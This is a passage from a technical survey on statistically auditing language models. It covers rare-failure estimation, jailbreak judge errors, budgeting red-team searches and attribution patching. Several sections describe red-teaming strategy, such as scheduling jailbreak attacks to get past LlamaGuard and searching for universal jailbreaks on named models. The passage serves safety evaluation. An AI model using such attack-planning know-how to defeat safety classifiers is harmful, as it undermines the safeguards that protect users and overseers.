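The score s measures how close the target token is to being the model's top choice, τ is the score at which the failure occurs, and the levels L_k rise from below every possible score up to τ. The method starts with activations from ordinary prompts and sets the first level so that a fixed share, such as half, pass. It discards the rest, copies those that passed, and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the level. It then sets a higher level and repeats. If half pass each time, an event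 with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 30 levels.

The ideal version of this procedure is unbiased, but this one has some bias because it draws activations from a fitted statistical distribution that only approximates the activations real prompts produce. Some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any prompt.

The better method depended on the loss. The multilevel method beat recombination at all three model sizes when Parulekar and Liu measured error on a log scale, which treats underestimates and overestimates alike. Recombination did better under Wu and Hilton's score because it tended to overestimate. An auditor deciding whether to release a model might prefer that bias, but would get more false alarms.

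The benchmark is less informative about the rarest events because its reference values for them are imprecise. At a failure probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts contain about four failures, so the reference value has a relative error of about 48%. Neither study tested a model with more than four layers or a failure longer than one token.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small sample

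Auditors can also use the worst prompts in a small sample to predict the worst in a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that the highest scores follow

$$\log\Pr(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

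Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, shows that many distributions have tails of approximately this form. For a deployment with n prompts, fitting the line's parameters a and b to the ten highest scores and extending the line gives the score that 1 in n prompts should exceed.

For example, suppose 1 in 100 sampled prompts has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 4/6. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had happened to have a probability of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast less sensitive to chance, but ten points are still very few.

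Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample.

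Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted any response containing a key word. In 75% of cases in that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

The forecast assumes that the ten worst prompts are far enough into the tail for the line to hold, and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distribution changes, as it will when people trying to misuse a model change their prompts after the first ones fail.

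Besides the worst prompt, many prompts that don't look dangerous individually can together create substantial risk. If each of 10,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probabilities with less compute. Angell and colleagues estimated them for 7,725 paraphrased requests and used 30% of the requests to predict how likely the rest were to include high probabilities. The predictions were accurate, but the random split probably put paraphrases of the same request on both sides, which makes this an easier test than predicting probabilities for genuinely new prompts.

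### How importance sampling goes wrong

In the example with two types of failure, a set of 500 samples has a 61% chance of containing no failures of the second type. The estimate is then about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. The auditor sees 100 failures with equal weights and calculates a relative error of 9%, with no sign that the second type is missing.

A proposal that weakens refusals could easily undersample some types of failure, since it may not make a careless agent any more likely to delete a database. Training a proposal on a signal that accompanies the failure carries the same risk. Yang and colleagues point out that a signal that is too broad only wastes samples, while one that leaves out some types of failure makes the proposal undersample them.

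The proposal can also miss failures if the auditor changes the definition of harm after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the harm threshold for the story-writing model and reused their existing samples, the error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%. The best weighted-ensemble versions stayed within 2% of the reference at the lowest threshold, because their samples came from the target model and had not been steered only towards the original failures.

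Judge errors distort estimates more here than in ordinary evaluations. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimate approaches about 11 in 10,000 as the auditor draws more samples. The effect varies more in small samples. In the example with 500 samples and equal weights on failures, the 400 harmless responses have an average weight of 1.25, compared with 0.0005 for a real failure. One false positive therefore typically adds 25 times the true rate to the estimate, and there is a 33% chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation but don't measure it.

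An auditor can remove most false positives by running an exact check on every flagged response, starting with the largest weights. To allow for missed failures as well, they can apply the corrected estimator to the weighted responses:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\Big[G_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(H_i-G_i)\Big],$$

where w_i is the weight p/q and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The best probability of an exact check is now proportional to the weight times the typical size of the residual, so high-weight responses get checked most often, even if the judge scored them as safe.

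The level of access to the model often decides which method an auditor can use.

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Responses |
| Rewriting responses, Dorman and colleagues | Responses, and the ability to continue one from any point |
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | The same, plus activations for the best version |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Model weights |
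| Fine-tuned proposal, Yang and colleagues | Model weights and training |
| Multilevel method, Parulekar and Liu | Activations |
| Forecasting, Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt |

Importance sampling is harder still for reasoning models and agents. The weight has to cover the hidden reasoning as well as the answer, and for a long agent run it is a product of ratios over many thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and conversations, but they tested it only on single responses without reasoning.

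### Diagnostics

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, computed from the weights of the failures:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, the three kinds of request had effective sample sizes between 1 and 6, which fits the large errors in their estimates. An auditor who sees values this low should report the estimate as unreliable or switch to a better proposal.

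The effective sample size can be high even when the estimate is poor. In the example with two types of failure, the effective sample size is about 100 when the sample contains only the first type. It drops to 2.3 if one failure of the second type appears, although the sample has become more informative. The same thing seems to have happened in the test on the story-writing model. In that test, 45% of the samples from the altered model were failures and the effective sample size was about 750, but the estimates varied so much across 40 runs that the method was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling.

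Comparing several complete runs with different random seeds is therefore a better test. Using a second proposal built in a different way is better still, since it may not miss the same failures. The auditor can also lower the harm threshold until failures are common enough to count by plain sampling, and check that the two methods give similar estimates at that threshold. The average weight over all the samples, including harmless ones, should be close to 1. A much lower average suggests that the proposal is missing responses that the target often gives.

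The most direct way to check the estimate is to spend part of the budget on plain samples. If importance sampling gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 but 10,000 plain samples contain three failures, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because the chance of seeing three or more would be about 0.015% if it were correct. If the plain samples contain no failures, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000.

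Importance sampling gives better evidence that a failure rate is high than that it is low. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, so it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, however bad the proposal. The true rate is therefore at least a twentieth of the estimate, with 95% confidence. Five independent runs give a much tighter lower bound, which is the lowest of the five estimates divided by 1.83. Both bounds apply to the rate at which the judge flags responses, so the auditor has to deal with false positives first. No similar upper bound exists, because the proposal may have missed failures it almost never produces. An auditor who wants to show that a rate is below some limit still needs enough plain samples to support the claim, or a good reason to think the proposal covers every type of failure.

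## Dividing a red-teaming budget between searching and confirming

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on a prompt the auditor already has. A red team also has to look for prompts that cause failures, then confirm that the failures are real. How it should divide its compute budget between searching and confirming depends on what the audit is meant to show.

An auditor who only has to prove that a failure is possible can search wherever failures seem likely, check the most suspicious outputs and stop at the first confirmed failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, contrast this "existence proof" with red-teaming that produces measurements. To estimate how often failures occur, the auditor has to choose prompts at random from a stated distribution and run exact checks on some outputs that look safe. The share of successful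 attempts in a search can't serve as a failure rate, because the search favors prompts likely to cause failures. An auditor who wants to show that no failure is easy to find needs the strongest search and also has to recheck attempts that seemed unsuccessful, since one missed success would overturn the conclusion.

### Success as a function of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

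$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from the most harmful of 392 responses to each request and the 31% from a single response, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random word choice and no jailbreak. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a different judge and a similar number of attempts, had reported less than 60% for most of the specialised jailbreaks it tried on that model.

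Some requests are much harder to break than others, so a single value of p gives poor forecasts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If A_n is the share of requests broken within n attempts, the share broken within a larger number N is then about

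$$A_N\approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where α is small if many requests are very resistant. Suppose 100 attempts break 40% of requests and α is 0.3. The formula predicts that 1,000 attempts will break 70%. If every request were equally hard, 1,000 attempts would break 99.4%.

In one study, 100 attempts per request predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 points for the baseline method. Rankings can also reverse as attempts increase. One attack in the study was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The forecast assumes independent attempts with the same method, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure.

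A single harmful output, correctly judged, proves that the model can produce it, but showing that an attack works reliably takes new runs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures consistency as the agent tests described earlier do, counting an attack as successful only if every repeat succeeds. The auditor should leave the original success out of the count, because the search selected it. If 1,000 prompts each work 1% of the time, trying each once will produce about ten successes, but rerunning those ten prompts will succeed only about 1% of the time.

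### Time to first failure

A success rate at one fixed budget doesn't measure how quickly the search succeeded. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, treat red-teaming as a survival problem, like a medical study that records how long patients live. They tested tool-using agents in multi-turn conversations, using 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks. For each prompt, an automated red team tried up to ten strategies of at most ten turns each and stopped at the first success. The number of strategies tried serves as the survival time.

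The discovery curve D(s) gives the share of prompts on which the agent has failed by strategy s. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of it is

$$D(s)=1-\prod_{k\le s}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right),$$

where n_k is the number of prompts still unbroken when strategy k begins and d_k is the number that it breaks. If the first strategy breaks 20 of 100 prompts and the second breaks 16 of the remaining 80, D(2) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

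Prompts that survive all ten strategies are right-censored, like the capped runs discussed earlier. Dropping them would make the agent look easier to break than it is, and calling them safe would assume that an eleventh strategy would also fail. When every censored run ends at the same limit, the estimate is the share of prompts broken so far. The formula becomes useful when some runs end early for an unrelated reason, such as a software fault, because it still counts those prompts for the strategies already tried on them.

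Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by adding up D(1) to D(10). Two agents that both fail on 60% of prompts could score 6 and 0.6, if all of one agent's failures come on the first strategy and all of the other's come on the tenth.

The effect of language is measured with a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed, so a ratio of 1.5 for French would mean that each strategy is about 1.5 times as likely to succeed in French as in English on the same harmful task. For Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% intervals for French, Ukrainian and Urdu were entirely above 1. For Qwen3-Next, those for Hindi and Telugu were entirely below 1. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. About one of the 18 intervals would exclude 1 by chance even if language had no effect, so the overall pattern is weak.

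GPT-5.1's failure rate was between 44% and 53% in individual languages, and 77% when a failure in any of the seven languages counted. But counting any language also allowed seven times as many attempts, which would have raised the rate somewhat even in a single language.

### Ordering a fixed library of tests

Red teams often know of more attacks than they can afford to try on every request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests ways of ordering 30 attacks when each request allows only five attempts. The simplest order puts the attacks with the best past success rates first. Semantic guidance adds a language model that reads descriptions of the request, the attacks and the target, then ranks the attacks. Live feedback updates the order after each request based on which attacks worked.

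Past success rates helped the most. On GPT-5.2 with no extra defence, using them raised the success rate within five attempts to 77%, compared with 19% for a random order. The table shows how much the other information helped, with and without LlamaGuard, a classifier that screens for harmful content. The last column gives the total tokens used, including the scheduler's own, divided by the success rate.

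| Defence | Information used | Success within five attempts | Attack tokens per request | Scheduler tokens per request | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Past rates | 77.0% | 3,535 | 0 | 4,600 |
| None | Past rates, semantic guidance | 79.0% | 3,357 | 11,885 | 19,300 |
| None | Past rates, live feedback | 77.6% | 2,426 | 0 | 3,100 |
| None | All three | 79.8% | 2,446 | 11,885 | 18,000 |
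| LlamaGuard | Past rates | 19.0% | 13,321 | 0 | 70,100 |
| LlamaGuard | Past rates, semantic guidance | 28.0% | 20,233 | 11,817 | 114,500 |
| LlamaGuard | Past rates, live feedback | 25.4% | 11,557 | 0 | 45,500 |
| LlamaGuard | All three | 34.6% | 10,731 | 11,817 | 65,200 |

Live feedback with past rates used the fewest tokens per success in both settings. However, about 90% of the scheduler's input was recently processed text, which usually costs less. If that text cost a tenth of the normal price, then under LlamaGuard, using all three kinds of information would cost the equivalent of about 37,600 tokens per success, less than live feedback with past rates. With no defence, live feedback with past rates would still be cheaper.

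Live feedback can lower the success rate, because the scheduler sometimes has to try attacks it knows little about. On Gemma 4 26B, where past rates already predicted success well, it lowered success on the first attempt from 59% to 50%. Live feedback helped most when the past rates were out of date. For example, under LlamaGuard, the attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten and the one that had ranked seventh became the best.

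*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed number of queries among attacks instead of putting the attacks in order. Its greedy algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack most improves the combined result per added query. The researchers tested the method on image classifiers, not language models. They built the allocations on 17 classifiers and tried them on 13 others, where the combined attacks came within 0.4 percentage points of their effectiveness on the first group.

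More queries can only add successful attacks, so a model's measured robustness can only fall. If a new model does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one did after 12,000, the auditor can reject it and save the other 8,000. A good result after 4,000 doesn't clear the new model, because later queries could still succeed. A program can check whether a classifier mislabelled an image, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful usually requires a judge. The same logic applies to language models if that judge is reliable, though the savings measured on image classifiers may not carry over.

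### Screening outputs with a cheap judge

Suppose a red team has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A low-compute judge catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 harmful outputs and 495 harmless ones, or 575 in total. The other 20 harmful outputs are among the 9,425 it didn't flag. Counting every flagged output as harmful would put the failure rate at 5.75% instead of 1%.

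An auditor who needs one confirmed failure should use the next exact check on a flagged output, because about one in seven flagged outputs is harmful, compared with one in 471 unflagged outputs. If an output costs 5 cents to produce and screen and an exact check costs $5, each confirmed failure costs about $6 in searching and $36 in checking. Halving the judge's false alarms would save about $15 per confirmed failure, while halving the cost of producing outputs would save $3.

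The answer changes if the auditor wants to estimate the failure rate. Checking all 575 flagged outputs finds 80 failures and misses 20 among the unflagged outputs. A random sample of 500 unflagged outputs contains about one of those 20 on average and has a 34% chance of containing none. These 1,075 checks estimate the number of harmful outputs with a standard error of about 19. Neyman's rule would assign 338 checks to flagged outputs and 737 to unflagged ones, which lowers the standard error to 17. The rule assigns more than two-thirds of the checks to unflagged outputs because there are so many of them, even though each one is very unlikely to be harmful.

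An auditor who wants to show that the judge missed few harmful outputs should also concentrate on the unflagged outputs. If 500 random checks of these 9,425 outputs find nothing harmful, about 54 could still be harmful. A second judge can make the search for harmful outputs more productive. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it will flag 486 of the unflagged outputs, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Two judges often make the same mistakes, though, so the auditor still needs to check a random sample of the outputs that both passed.

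The best place for the next check also depends on whether the judge tends to miss failures or raise false alarms. In tests reported in *JailMeter* (2026), one widely used method caught only 26% of successful jailbreaks, so most would be among the unflagged outputs. Another caught 99%, but only 29% of its flags were correct. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that surface changes that left the harmful text intact reversed the verdicts of general-purpose model judges between 57% and 100% of the time. It recommends correcting the reported success rate for the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the worked example, that correction gives 0.8%, because it removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed failures.

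*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its automated judge against 600 human labels. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. For the two models that failed often, the sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, which can understate a judge's miss rate. In the worked example, checking 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs would find about 35 harmful ones in the first group and 0.5 in the second, giving an apparent miss rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 20%. If the judge flagged only a minority of responses in the full study, it probably missed more than 23.6% of the jailbreaks there. An auditor can correct for this by weighting each group by its true size.

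### Why a failed search proves so little

A weak search makes a model look safer than it is. In the scheduling study, an auditor who used the old attack order under LlamaGuard would have reported a 19% success rate, when a better order succeeded 34.6% of the time. Talokar and colleagues also tested their tool-using agents with a red-teaming method designed for chatbots. With five strategies per prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 5% for harmful task completion under that method and 30% under their own. Replacing the model that planned their attacks with a weaker one lowered another agent's average score from 69.7% to 58.8%, while weaker models in the other roles changed it by less than 3 points. On this evidence, a red team with limited compute should use weaker models in the other roles before using a weaker planner.

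Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI compared random and expert search directly. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, while an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one dangerous domain, such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal jailbreaks | Expert attacks that were universal jailbreaks |
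|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

An auditor who ran only 50 of the random attacks would have had a 40% chance of finding nothing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though nearly half of the expert's attacks worked. Random search was still useful for locating weaknesses. For the two vulnerable models, ranking the domains by its success rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

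To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack succeeded on at least half of these, they tested it on 24 new requests, and they ran only the survivors on all 72. An attack that truly works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the first screen, so screening loses few good attacks. Judge errors may eliminate many more. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

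With no successes in 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way would succeed in this test. The library's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so even if the sample represented them all equally, 300,000 could still work. The bound also doesn't cover methods outside the library. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they cost too much to run at this scale, but note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They therefore report only a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak for these two models, and say that passing the test "does not guarantee security".

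An auditor with budget left after a search like this should usually try a different method. Another 1,000 random attacks without a success would lower the bound only from 0.3% to 0.15%, and would still not test the model against attacks that adapt.

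## Estimating the effects of model components and verifying a few exactly

Once a red team has confirmed a failure, an auditor may want to know which parts of the model produce it. Each layer contains attention heads and neurons to check; the neurons process the information at each word. Activation patching measures the effect of one component exactly, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once.

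Both methods need a pair of prompts and a metric. In a standard test, indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt might be "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Ana gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Tom". The contrasting prompt swaps a name so that the right answer changes. The metric L is a number calculated from the model's output, often the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right word minus its raw score for a wrong one.

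Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Activation patching replaces a with a′, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the effect

$$\Delta=L(a')-L(a).$$

Attribution patching multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the metric at the clean activation:

$$g=(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Activation patching takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per component, while attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. The difference is large for small components such as neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each token as separate. Patching them all at ten forward passes a second would take more than eight years,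 and an audit normally averages over many prompts.

Attribution patching can rank components well even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the connections between components. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. But the method was still useful for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections behind a behaviour. Across three tasks, it recovered circuits that researchers had worked out by hand better on average than an automated method based on activation patching. The best results on the Python task came from using attribution patching to discard most connections and exact patching to prune the rest.

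Attribution patching is useless when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original model's. KL divergence is zero before any patch and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero and every component gets an estimate of zero.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from a to a′. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption causes the method to miss important components.

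One involves attention. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier word by comparing a vector called a query with that word's key, another vector, and then converting the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, that word's weight follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the input to this curve is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the contrasting one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 8 is about 0.0003, and multiplying it by the input change of −10 gives an estimate of −0.003, about 260 times too small.

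The fix is to recalculate the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

In the other situation, a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If a gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

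To counter this, GradDrop recomputes the estimates once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values. If the indirect effect in the example passes through just one layer of a 32-layer model, dropping that layer leaves an estimate of 1.0, and GradDrop's average is about 0.04, compared with the original estimate of 0.01. That is still too low, but it moves the component up the list. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer.

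AtP\* is attribution patching with both fixes. In one test on the attention components of Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recalculating attention. Among neurons, GradDrop recovered three large false negatives. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as the explanation predicts, but the third had no direct effect, so something else must have hidden it. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompts, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop for single pairs of prompts. For effects averaged over many prompts, they recommend only the attention fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

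### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes:

$$\Delta\approx g+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. H reflects everything that happens in the network after the component. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, so a correction that looks only at the component can't work.

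When the patch is large, a single correction can be far off. The multi-step version divides the patch into smaller steps and applies the formula at each one. In the attention example, the true change is −0.88. The gradient alone gives −0.003, and the one-step correction gives −0.02 because the curvature at the starting point is also close to zero. Using five steps gives −0.95.

The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In factual completion, the model has to supply a fact.

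| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The five-step version removed more than 80% of the error on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, but removed very little on factual completion. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

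Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, so it can flag components that attribution patching ranks low. One GPT-2 head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked only 27th by attribution patching. The score flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In one test, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. However, the score contains the same second-order term as the correction, so an auditor who calculates it for every component has already computed the one-step correction. Flagging would mainly save compute on the multi-step version.

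Exact checks often take less compute than correcting the estimates. A one-step correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each component, whereas an exact check needs only a forward pass. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the two on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Applying the one-step correction to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates took about 19 seconds per layer. Exact checks on the largest estimates left a smaller error after 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. The five-step correction took 169 seconds for 256 neurons, longer than the 53 to 125 seconds needed to patch all 14,336 exactly. These timings depend on the hardware and on how well the software runs checks in parallel, so an auditor should time a few exact checks before choosing a second-order method.

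### Verifying in order of estimated effect

The simplest way to use a limited number of exact checks is to sort the components by the absolute size of their estimated effects and patch them exactly, starting with the largest. Kramár and colleagues call this verification. It removes false positives among the components it checks, because exact patching shows when a component with a large estimate has no real effect. They judge an approximation by how many passes this procedure takes to find the components with the largest true effects. On this measure, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried except their own improved version of it.

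Verifying only the components with the largest estimated effects can't find important components with low estimates, just as checking only the transcripts with the highest harm scores can't find harmful ones that a judge scored as safe.

False negatives were a small minority in the tests on Pythia-12B, but because they were far down the list, finding all of the most important components took much more work than finding 90% of them. An auditor who wants to find the main contributors to a behaviour can usually stop early, but claiming that no other component matters requires evidence about the components that were not verified.

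### Bounding the largest missed effect

A random sample of exact checks would probably miss a single important component among thousands. Kramár and colleagues address this by patching many of the remaining components at once.

For each run, the auditor puts every unverified component into a subset with probability p, patches the whole subset, and measures the total effect. After many runs, the estimated effect of component n is

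$$\hat I(n)=\text{average effect of subsets with }n\;-\;\text{average effect of subsets without }n.$$

Every run gives some information about every component. The auditor then chooses a threshold θ and tests, for each component, whether the data rule out an effect of θ or more. The test statistic is

$$t_n=\frac{\theta-|\hat I(n)|}{s_n},$$

where s_n is the standard error of the estimate. The smallest θ that the test rules out for every component is an upper bound on the largest missed effect. Testing thousands of components doesn't weaken the guarantee. If one of them really has an effect above θ, the bound is wrong only if the test for that particular component fails, which happens at most 5% of the time at 95% confidence.

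Suppose 10,000 components remain, and the auditor patches 1,000 random subsets, each containing about a tenth of them. If the measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across subsets, each component's estimate has a standard error of about 0.005. Even if no component has any effect, the largest of the 10,000 estimates will be about 0.02 by chance, and allowing for its uncertainty gives an upper bound of about 0.03. Patching each component separately would take ten times as many runs. The auditor would need about 4,000 subsets to halve the bound.

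The method saves more compute when the audit covers many prompts, because each run can use a different random pair of prompts, while verifying 1,024 components takes 1,024 runs for every pair.

The bound relies on additivity, the assumption that patching a group of components has the same effect as the sum of patching each one alone. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for component n is centred on

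$$I(n)+p\sum_{m\neq n}\sigma_{nm},$$

where I(n) is the true effect of patching n alone and σ_nm is the extra effect of patching n and m together. When components back each other up, patching both does more damage than the separate effects suggest, so the estimate is too high and the bound errs on the side of caution. The opposite happens when components form a chain and patching any link breaks the behaviour, because a second broken link adds nothing. For example, if a component has a true effect of 0.10 and its interactions add up to −0.8, its estimate at p = 0.1 is centred on 0.02. The auditor could then report a bound of 0.03 and miss an effect of 0.10.

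A smaller p reduces this error. At p = 0.01, the estimate is centred on 0.092, but the component appears in only about 10 of the 1,000 subsets, so the auditor needs many more runs. As a check, the auditor can repeat the diagnostic with a different p and see whether the largest estimates change. The statistical test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. When that is doubtful, Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results.

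### Correcting the unmeasured components

Exact checks can also improve the estimates for unchecked components. In Zhang and colleagues' GUIDED-AP method, the auditor uses some of the checks to learn what errors attribution patching makes on a prompt. The errors for many components on the same prompt have the same sign, so a single correction can improve thousands of estimates.

In the main experiments, the budget was 256 exact checks per layer. The auditor first sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and draws eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot. After patching them exactly, the auditor calculates the median residual and adds it to the estimate of every neuron that gets no exact check. The remaining 192 checks go to the largest estimates outside the pilot. The final value for neuron i is

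$$\hat\Delta_i=\begin{cases}\Delta_i & \text{if measured exactly}\\ g_i+\operatorname{median}_{j\in\text{pilot}}(\Delta_j-g_j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The corrected estimator uses the mean residual because it estimates an overall average. GUIDED-AP uses the median because it is meant to reduce the typical error on individual components, and a few very large residuals can pull the mean far from the typical residual. On Gemma-2-9B, replacing the median with the mean cut the improvement on IOI from 17% to 5%.

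Every check in the pilot is one that the auditor could have spent on another large estimate. The total reduction in absolute error, compared with verification alone, is

$$H-E-C.$$

H is the error that the best shift would remove from the unmeasured components. E is the part of that reduction lost because the pilot's median differs from the best shift, and C is the error that the checks displaced by the pilot would have removed. The pilot is worthwhile when H is greater than E + C. This tends to happen when the unmeasured residuals mostly share a sign and cluster around their median, and when the largest estimates left unchecked have small errors.

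For factual completion on Gemma-2-9B, the best shift would have removed about 27.4% of the error left by verification alone. The pilot's imprecision reduced that gain by 0.8 percentage points and the loss of the displaced checks reduced it by another 0.4, so the net gain was 26.2%. A pilot of 64 is enough to put its median between about the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all the residuals with 95% confidence. If the residuals in that range are similar, any value within it works well. In a separate test of pilot sizes, a pilot of 32 did about as well as one of 64.

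With the same running time as verification alone, GUIDED-AP reduced the average error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement, which tests whether the model chooses "is" or "are". On Qwen3-32B, where 256 checks cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, it reduced the average error by 14% to 18%.

The pilot has to represent the components that the auditor won't measure. Zhang and colleagues also tried using all 256 checks on the largest estimates and shifting the remaining estimates by the median residual of those checks. The table shows the resulting errors relative to verification alone.

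| Task on Gemma-2-9B | Verification alone | Verification, shifting the rest by the top-ranked median | GUIDED-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual completion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
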